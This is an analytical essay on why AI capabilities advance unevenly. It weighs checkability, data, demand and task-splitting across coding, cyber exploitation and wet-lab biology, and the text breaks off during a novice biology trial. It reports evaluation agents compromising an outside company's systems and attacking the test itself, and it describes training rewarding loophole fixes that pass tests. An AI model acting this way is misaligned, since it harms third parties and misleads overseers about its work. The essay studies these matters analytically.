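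OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete the work that its researchers give them. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Writing that code is ordinary programming, which a developer can test for speed and correct output, yet it had the lowest success rate. Those tasks may have been longer or more intricate, but the ranking is still some evidence against the idea that checkability predicts success task by task.

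These workplace horizons are much shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Much of this gap may come from how the tasks are timed. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting fully for that would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, close to the two or three that Greenblatt gave for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

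In March, Greenblatt didn't think the gap was growing rapidly, while Naam says it grows every month. Both could be partly right, judging by OpenAI's figures. A rough fit of METR's curve to the two task lengths that OpenAI reports gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the result is consistent with agents completing increasingly difficult tasks some of the time while remaining nearly as unreliable on short ones.

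### What benchmarks leave out

METR acknowledges in its cross-domain study that benchmark tasks usually cost little to run and score, which makes them easier targets for reinforcement learning than most real work. METR has a practical reason to keep scoring quick, since it runs each model six times on each task, or roughly 1,000 attempts in total. If a person needed an hour to grade each attempt, grading a new model would take about 25 weeks of full-time work.

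Large parts of human work therefore hardly appear in the data. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks mostly don't test their key skills. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's statement that no task in its original suite involved interacting with other autonomous agents, so the suite excluded negotiation almost by definition. Lee adds that colleagues may not agree, even afterwards, on whether someone did a job well.

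Benchmarks for skills that are partly hard to check tend to score the part that a program can check. For example, METR found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the project. The tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR reports more generally that agents do substantially worse under holistic scoring than under automatic scoring, so even in software, benchmark success rates depend partly on what automatic scoring leaves out.

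The selection also affects claims about speed. METR found exponential growth in every domain it could measure, but skills that no benchmark covers could still be improving very slowly. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up. Even estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research depend on checkable tests. METR concluded in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the measure was scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

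More human grading would help, but long tasks are expensive even before grading. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's tests of evaluation design and philosophical argument are a good start, but measuring a trend will require repeating them on later models. None of the AI-designed evaluations was useful in November 2026, so models could be a few months or many years away from designing a useful one.

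## Does coding lead because it is checkable, or because of demand and data?

Checkability is only one possible reason AI leads in software. Programs can check code, but the web is also full of code to learn from, companies pay well for coding tools, and a large program splits into small pieces. The cause matters to anyone who wants to speed up a lagging skill. If coding leads mainly because companies have spent the most on it, a government or a charity could pay for similar work on forecasting or mediation. That money would probably achieve much less if coding leads because of automatic checks.

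### Four explanations

If the explanation behind Wei's law is right, coding leads because tests can score millions of attempts. Models should then improve quickly at anything a program can score, even if nobody makes money from it. Within software, they should improve sooner at writing code that runs than at writing code that colleagues enjoy maintaining.

Another explanation is that programmers have put an enormous amount of code online, often with its tests and a record of every change. If that is why coding leads, models should do best on the kinds of programs people write most often and do poorly on unusual ones, even when the results are easy to test.

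Commercial demand could also explain coding's lead. Businesses buy coding tools, and AI developers write code all day with their own models, so they notice faults quickly. They also have an extra motive to fix them, because a better model helps them build its successor. If demand explains the lead, profitable skills should advance even where checks are poor, and checkable skills that nobody pays for should lag.

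Finally, people can write and repair most parts of a large program separately, so a model may finish a huge project without understanding much of it at once. If this explains the lead, models should complete huge projects whose parts are independent but fail at much shorter ones whose parts all depend on one another.

Many of the best-known successes fit all four explanations. A March 2026 entry in Willison's *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”* (2026) describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, set a coding agent to work on Liquid, a program for building web pages from templates. The agent ran about 120 experiments and made Liquid 53% faster, although hundreds of people had been improving it for 20 years. Liquid had 974 tests, its code had long been public, a company depended on it, and the gains came from dozens of small separate changes. To tell the explanations apart, we need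 cases that lack at least one of these advantages.

### Karpathy's revised account

In a November 2025 post, Karpathy called verifiability the feature that best predicts what a neural network can learn. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, he gave two reasons for the progress in coding and in finding security flaws. He said that these fields offer explicit rewards, such as passed tests, and that they are worth more to business customers, so most of the team works on them. Later that month, at the investment firm Sequoia's conference (20 April, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026), he shortened these reasons to "verifiable" plus "labs care".

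A longer version appears in Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026):

$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

Training attention means how much a company emphasises a task when it trains a model, including the practice environments it builds. Data coverage means how well the training data represents the task. Karpathy published the formula, but it appears in a summary that a language model wrote from a transcript of the talk and his earlier posts. The edited transcript has only the shorter pair. In his own post about the talk (2026), Karpathy says that revenue and market size determine what companies include in reinforcement learning, but adds that he is still not fully satisfied with this account. The formula is therefore best read as a list of things that matter.

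Taken literally, Karpathy's formula conflicts with one of his own examples. It multiplies economic value by the other factors, so a skill with almost no economic value should show almost no spike. Hardly anyone buys a language model to play chess, yet Karpathy recalls that chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, he thinks because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. Economic value probably works mostly through the other factors, by giving companies a reason to collect data and build environments, in which case the formula counts it twice. A skill can improve without a market if a company has some other reason to make the effort.

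Chess also counts against checkability as a complete explanation. GPT-4 played better than GPT-3.5, but a program could check who had won just as easily before that improvement. Dubach (2026), in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, calls the improvement "the proof point" for the idea that models become good at what companies train them on. That is too strong, since GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Karpathy doesn't report a version trained without the extra chess games.

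### Differences within software

Comparisons within software are more useful because demand for coding tools is high throughout. In October 2025, Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot from start to finish. He found coding agents "net unhelpful" in writing it. In an interview that Willison quotes, he said they were good at common code but kept misunderstanding nanochat because they had memorized the usual ways of doing things and he had chosen others. Anyone can run nanochat and see whether the chatbot trains, so the problem seems to come more from the agents' training data than from any difficulty in checking the code.

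By March 2026, Karpathy had built a system in which an agent ran hundreds of experiments on better ways to train nanochat. The code was still unusual, but now the agent had a score to improve. This may be evidence that a good check can make up for scarce examples, but we can't tell from the comparison how much the score contributed. By Karpathy's account, the models had also improved sharply in December, and adjusting an existing program is easier than designing one.

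Code quality tests the two explanations from the other direction, because public examples are plentiful but automatic checks cover only part of it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as written. This is roughly what we would expect if coding leads because it is checkable.

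However, the problems included formatting and linting (scanning code for violations of a project's style rules), both of which a program can do in seconds. Agents therefore fell short on some things that were easy to check, perhaps because nobody had included them in the reward. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) also warns against treating the gap between passing the tests and winning a maintainer's approval as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. More careful prompting or some human feedback might remove part of it.

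Karpathy gives a similar explanation for the bloated, repetitive code that models often write. He suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough, and thinks companies haven't got round to fixing this. His example is microGPT, a program that trains and runs a small language model in a single file. He kept asking a model to simplify the code, and it couldn't. A program could count the lines and check that the code still worked, which would be a reasonable start, though not a full test of elegance. So models may write bloated code more because companies haven't trained them to simplify it than because simplicity can't be checked.

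### Splitting large projects

Greenblatt estimates that models can complete easily checked software projects that would take humans months or years. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, objected that models succeed at the very longest of these tasks mainly because the work is easy to divide and hand out, and that training against checks helps less.

The commenter proposed a different way to measure a project's length. Suppose an unlimited supply of people work on the project in turn, each for only T hours. The length is the smallest T that lets the project succeed. For example, a team rebuilding an existing program might have 1,000 failing tests that each take about two hours to fix. The whole job would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. But a newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, make the fix and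 rerun all the tests to check that nothing else broke. If the fixes are independent, T could be only a few hours.

Real projects are less tidy, and the commenter guessed that T for Greenblatt's projects would be a few days or a week. By this measure, an AI that finishes a year-long project has shown that it can do a week's connected work many times over. It may still fail at a month-long project that one person has to keep in mind as a whole.

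In the comments below Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt largely accepted this. He thought a figure of a few days was reasonably likely, and said that his own scaffold mostly worked by dividing tasks. He disagreed more about the implications, arguing that a one-week horizon on this measure could still speed up AI research a lot if the total labour stayed within about 100 times what the job normally takes. AI systems may also become better than people at taking over half-finished work, because they can read a large set of notes very quickly.

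Neither of them measured T, and the outcome of Greenblatt's projects fits both accounts. The commenter expected a huge rotating team to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and to leave code that was hard to maintain. Greenblatt's results did have bugs and poor code quality, but a model trained mainly to pass tests would produce the same faults even if it did the whole job in one go.

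Splitting a task into parts also depends on being able to check the work. The newcomer in the example can safely repair one part of the program because the tests would reveal any damage to the others. Without tests, each person would need to understand most of the program before changing anything, and T would rise. But a task can be easy to check and still hard to split. Greenblatt gives the example of programs built around difficult algorithms, where progress requires an idea about the whole design. Another example is the AI research problem on which his set-up made little progress. An easy check seems to help most when a series of small improvements can reach the goal.

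This weakens one piece of evidence for premise 2. Years-long software projects are the most impressive results on checkable tasks, but much of that success may come from how people organise the work after the model is trained.

### Cases that separate the explanations

The table lists cases that lack some of the advantages. The middle columns are rough judgements, because nobody has measured demand or data for these tasks on a common scale.

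| Case | Automatic check | Direct demand | Public examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Low | Many | Time horizon similar to software's in METR's 2025 comparison |
| Research mathematics | For proofs in formal language | Low | Many | Striking specific results, no major new theory (Patel) |
| Legal work | Rarely | High | Many | Every model scored zero on the law tasks in GDPx (2026) |
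| Operating a computer | Often | High | Few | Horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than software's in 2025, with similar growth |
| Chess | Yes | Low | Many, after OpenAI added them | Large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (Karpathy, 2026) |
| Writing nanochat | Partly | High for coding tools | Few of its kind | Agents "net unhelpful" in October 2025 (Karpathy) |

Mathematics is the strongest evidence against demand as the full explanation, because it shows that a skill can advance quickly without much of a market. Few customers pay for answers to competition problems, yet models improved at them about as fast as they did at software. The small market doesn't prove that companies invested little, since they may have wanted prestige or hoped that training in mathematics would improve reasoning elsewhere.

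AI's progress also differs between parts of mathematics. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that AI has produced impressive specific results, such as counterexamples to conjectures, but no new theory on the scale of topology or group theory. A program can verify a proof written in a formal language, but it can't decide whether a new concept will be fruitful. Greenblatt, his guest, doubts that the difference is so sharp. He thinks models already produce small pieces of new theory, and points out that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics. AI's failure to do something that difficult is therefore weak evidence about whether checkability drives progress.

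Clients spend heavily on law, and courts publish huge numbers of judgments, yet the GDPx scores on the law tasks were zero. This suggests that checks are important, though the law tasks may simply have been harder than the others.

Computer use has both demand and automatic checks, but people rarely publish recordings of their clicks and keystrokes with an explanation of what they were trying to do. The low start and similar growth may mean that data mostly determines where a skill starts, while checks determine how quickly it improves once training begins. That would fit GRPO's need for at least an occasional success. But the evidence is a single, noisy case.

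Some of the apparent gap between coding and conversation comes from which model a company uses in each product, rather than from what a model can learn. Willison points out that ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's coding agent, which explains much of the enormous difference in ability between the two.

### Spending and the direction of cause

Knowing how much AI companies spend on training environments in each field would help answer this question. Karpathy says companies build more environments where the economic value is higher, such as in code, but he gives no amounts. In Patel's interview, Greenblatt presumes that companies already train on small AI research tasks, but he gives no amounts either.

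Spending totals would have to be compared with how much each skill improved. Suppose a company spends $10 million on coding environments and $1 million on negotiation, and coding improves five times as much on some common scale. Negotiation has then gained twice as much per dollar, and low spending is a good explanation for its slower progress. If coding improves fifty times as much, it has gained five times as much per dollar, which would suggest better checks or data. Even this comparison would somewhat favour the field with less funding, because the first million usually pays for the easiest improvements.

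Spending is hard to separate from checkability as a cause because checkable fields attract investment. A company that can measure progress cheaply gets more improvement for its money, sells a better product and has more to invest in the next round of development. The effect of public code is also hard to separate, since the same projects often supply both the examples and the tests.

Demand also leads companies to create checks. Greenblatt gives two reasons why models are especially good at AI research: companies are trying very hard to make them so, and the work is fairly easy to verify. But much of it becomes easy to verify only after someone has prepared a small version. A company that wants a better AI researcher can't train a frontier model thousands of times to score thousands of ideas, so it can instead ask a model to train a tiny one on eight chips and reward it for reaching a given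 accuracy faster. Practice on the tiny version may not help with the full-sized one, though Greenblatt expects the transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

Companies can also buy data. Patel thinks data from human experts underlies most current AI progress. If he is right, abundant data is partly a result of demand, and a field with few public examples could catch up if someone paid experts to produce more.

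### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could separate these factors by fixing the budget and varying the training data and the source of the reward. They could invent a programming language, so that no public code in it exists, and translate a large collection of ordinary programs into it. Some copies of a model would train on the translations first, while others would get only the manual. Each copy would then make the same number of attempts at the same tasks. Tests that run the code would set the reward for half the copies, and a judge model that reads the code without running it would set the reward for the rest.

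All the copies would then attempt two sets of long projects, matched for how long they take people. Projects in one set would have nearly independent parts, and projects in the other would have parts that constantly affect one another. If automatic checks matter most, the copies trained against tests should gain the most from training, even without the translations. If data matters most, the copies that studied the translations should do best, whichever reward they were trained with. If being able to split a project into separate parts matters most, every copy should do far better on the first set, and the differences in training should matter much less.

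Demand can't explain any difference among these copies, because the researchers spend the same on each. To estimate the effect of demand, they would have to spend as much on a field such as law or mediation as on coding, pay for the best graders they could find, and measure how much of coding's lead remained. That would be expensive, and results from a small model might not hold for the largest ones.

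An easier trial could use code quality. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that engineers save a copy of a project and a rough description of the task before they start. After they finish, an AI system turns the description into a precise specification and a set of conditions for a judge model. The engineers can then check the judge, or grade an AI's attempt themselves, with much less effort than an outsider would need, because they have just done the work.

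With enough of these tasks, researchers could train one copy of a model to pass tests and another to win the engineers' approval, giving each the same number of attempts. Maintainers would review code from both without knowing which copy wrote it. If the approval-trained copy soon wrote code that they accepted, Karpathy would probably be right that quality has lagged because companies haven't trained for it. If it needed many times more attempts, the weaker check would itself be holding the skill back.

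## Why does finding software exploits improve so quickly?

Exploits are easier to score than code quality because a machine can usually check whether an exploit works. An exploit is a way to use a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner never allowed.

### What the machine checks

The simplest check is whether the model can make a program crash. The model supplies an input, a test program runs on it, and a monitoring tool records whether the program failed in a way that sound software wouldn't. Other checks require the model to retrieve a secret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses capture-the-flag challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes these as finding and exploiting weaknesses to retrieve hidden "flags". A flag can be a random string that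 only a successful intruder could read, so the checker only has to compare two strings. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to reach a protected machine.

This task does well on most of Wei's five properties. Success is objective because graders can't disagree about whether a string matches. Developers can run many copies of a simulated network at once, which makes the check scalable, and they can restore each copy afterwards, which meets Karpathy's condition that the environment be resettable.

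Lucky guesses also add very little noise to the check. Guessing could inflate scores on AIME, but a random flag of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The remaining noise comes from models that get the flag in a way the tester didn't intend, for example by attacking the test itself. Agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised an outside company's systems.

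Feedback is sometimes slow, because an attempt can take hours even though the comparison is instant. On AISI's hardest range, a typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. If every attempt took that long, the roughly 650 rounds of attempts in R1-Zero's training would have lasted about 14 months. Short exercises are therefore much better for training than whole networks.

Whether a model can earn partial reward depends on the exercise. Capturing a single flag is pass or fail, but a long attack has stages that a program can count. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average. A model rewarded for each step could learn from attempts like these even if none of them reached the end.

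### AISI's measurements

AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

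Two newer models then exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If that had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

Six tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely, and AISI has timed people on only slightly more than a third of the full suite. The trend is more reliable, since leaving out any one model moves the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The token limit also lowers scores, and AISI says that without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

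The ranges test whether a model can link many steps together. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a person 20 hours.

| Range | Model | AISI's report | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
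| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 is, by itself, weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, results at least that far apart would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence.

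The Zero Energy results are much harder to attribute to luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July tests.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. AISI could still score every run, because a model passed by supplying the right secret. Scoring this kind of task doesn't require knowing how to solve it, so people can set problems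 they can't solve themselves.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median cost was $168. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models: AISI had disabled their safeguards, one standard Windows protection was off, and security updates dated from before September. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials.

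### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's own assessment points the same way. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds. A model reaches this level in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
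- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

The company had first treated a model as "High" only in February. It has since classified GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, as "Critical" too.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

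This is a company's assessment of its own product, but outside tests broadly agree. The security firm Irregular tests models on current off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. The Zero Energy runs are relevant to the second condition because AISI gave the models a goal and no hints.

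### Direct training or general coding ability?

A model that can read a large program to repair it can also read it to find a weakness. Models may therefore have become better at finding exploits because they became better at coding, without much practice at finding exploits specifically.

Several pieces of evidence fit the idea that cyber skill improves along with general coding and research skill. In August, when OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software results at the same success rate. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which seems more like general research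 skill than a rehearsed routine.

AISI also found the gains in more than one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. We would expect this if every company trains hard on code, but also if they all train on hacking exercises.

There is less evidence that developers train models directly on security tasks. Karpathy said that finding security flaws offers explicit rewards, but he didn't describe a particular training run. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and respect security restrictions, but doesn't say whether Astra also practised writing exploits. General coding ability probably explains a good part of the progress, but no one will know how much until a developer trains two otherwise identical models, one with security exercises and one without.

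If models learned to find exploits mostly by learning to code, the skill would have improved quickly even if exploits had been hard to check. Its fast improvement would then be evidence that training on checkable tasks works and that what models learn transfers to closely related work, but weaker evidence that a skill's own checkability determines when models acquire it. In that case, leaving hacking exercises out of training also wouldn't slow the skill much while companies kept improving their coding models.

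### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders also need to find flaws, so they can train on the same checks. Repairing those flaws is harder to score, because one input is enough to show that a program is broken, while a repair has to stop every similar input and keep everything else working.

Suppose a clinic's booking program crashes when a patient's surname has more than 64 letters. A model could stop the crash by rejecting every surname longer than 12 letters. The original exploit would then fail, and the clinic's tests would all pass if they included only short names, but patients with longer surnames could no longer book. A model trained against those tests could learn to make such repairs routinely, because training reinforces loopholes that work consistently.

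The best public figures on finding and repairing software flaws come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams entered automated systems in the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of those, at $152 per fix. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws.

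In the contest, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and repaired 80% of those they found, so repair wasn't the weak point. AI systems may be able to both find and repair flaws well when the tests are good. But maintainers judge a fix by more than its tests, so the repair rate would probably be lower in ordinary projects.

The contest also took place in a simulated environment, so nobody had to install a repair on a system in use. To address this, DARPA and its partner agency set aside another $1.4 million, which finalists receive only if infrastructure organisations measurably adopt their tools.

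Installing repairs is slow for reasons that better models don't directly fix. A security executive explains in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* that older industrial systems can be difficult to patch or unable to run modern security controls. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* that AI may reveal more vulnerabilities than organisations can sort through and deal with. An organisation that learns of 500 flaws a month but can safely install only 300 repairs will have a backlog of 2,400 after a year, and finding flaws faster will increase it.

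Later defensive programmes mostly try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. How much either programme helps depends on how many organisations run the repaired software, which money and access don't guarantee.

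The head start may also be short. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's to appear in 2027. He advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

### Detection, targets and real damage

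A real intruder usually has to avoid being noticed. AISI says its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh as saying that the Zero Energy results don't show a model could evade a capable team.

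A program can partly check whether a model avoids detection. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how the consultancy scored models on what traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors proved, and a program could just as easily count the alarms a model sets off. But a model that learns to avoid one set of alarms may do badly against people who notice something odd and change their defences. Such people are hard to simulate for the same reason as the supplier in a price negotiation.

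Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol was strong at finding vulnerabilities but had clear limits in operational security and coordinating an attack. This is roughly the pattern to expect if skills improve faster when their results are easier to check. Sol also did worse when it had to make quick decisions. Astra has since overtaken Sol on the Zero Energy range, but that range didn't test stealth against people.

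Choosing a target is harder to score than finding an exploit. Tests specify the target in advance. In a real attack, the value of a target depends on what the attacker wanted and on consequences that may take months to appear, and nobody can restore the victim's systems and try again.

These gaps protect people less than they seem to, because a human can fill them. A criminal who already knows which company to attack may need help only with the parts that models can practise well. Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

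Effects on real organisations are the hardest to judge from a test. Zero Energy was smaller and tidier than most company networks, with no cloud services or real users, but many real networks are less secure than it was. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK business networks on their own. Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe.

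AI-assisted attacks have hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, neither of which requires an unknown software flaw. To work out how much damage AI caused, investigators would have to estimate what the same attackers could have done without it.

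## Do slow laboratory tests hold back weapons-relevant biology?

A program can instantly check a flag captured in a hacking exercise, but someone has to carry out a biological procedure to be sure it works. If easy checks drive progress in AI, skills relevant to biological weapons should advance more slowly than skills relevant to hacking, and premise 3 of the argument would have a large exception.

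### What a laboratory check costs

A wet-lab experiment, which uses physical samples rather than data, is a poor source of training reward. It takes days or weeks and uses up materials and staff time. Its results vary even when nobody deliberately changes anything. Unlike a simulated network, it also can't restart from an identical copy, because no two batches of cells are quite the same.

A software test that takes five seconds can run 17,280 times a day on one machine, or about 17 million times a day on 1,000 machines. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a much slower series of laboratory tests, in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory, tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a harmless fluorescent protein. The work took six months, according to R&D World, or about 200 tests a day. The 1,000 machines could run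 36,000 software tests in three minutes.

R&D World also reports that the best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, but that is the cost of the protein, not of a test. If each test cost $1, including robots and staff, matching the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would cost $5.3 million. On computers that rent for 5 cents an hour, 5.3 million five-second checks would cost about $370. The laboratory tests would cost far more, but a leading AI company could easily afford them.

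The time each round takes is the harder problem. The laboratory tested about 6,000 mixtures per round, not far short of the 8,192 attempts R1-Zero made per round, but it completed only six rounds in six months. At that pace, R1-Zero's 650 or so rounds would take 54 years. This reaction gives a result the same day, so a laboratory that ran one round a day could finish in under two years. However, the reaction is unusually quick because it doesn't involve living cells. Tests on living cells have to wait for the cells to grow, and extra robots can only increase the number of tests in each round.

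An earlier OpenAI project, *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), shows how much results can vary. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine procedure for copying DNA, and scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio carried them out in cycles of one to two days. Over five rounds, they tested 44 versions of one step, measuring each once. When they retested the best eight, many of the improvements shrank.

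We should expect this when picking the best of 44 noisy measurements, because some of the winners were just lucky. Training a model on single measurements would also reward luck, and measuring everything three times would triple the cost. Results also depend on who does the work. When a robot repeated part of the experiment, it got roughly a tenth as many cell colonies as the scientists, although the improvement over the standard procedure was similar (2.13-fold against 2.39-fold). Raw scores from different laboratories may therefore not be comparable.

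### Knowledge and practical skill

Knowledge of biology is much easier to check, because a program can mark answers against a key. It can do this for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58%, against an expert average of 22.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. On a second test of pathogen knowledge, every model the report evaluated beat the experts, with scores from 48.3% to 61%.

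These scores are weaker evidence of what a person can do with a model's help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices who took the virology test with AI assistance scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The comparison is rough because the novices may have had older models, but it suggests that much of a model's ability is lost when the user doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a good answer.

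Practical work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Some practical skills, such as keeping steady hands, can't be tested with an answer key. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. In a physical laboratory, the difference was much smaller.

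### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

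Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

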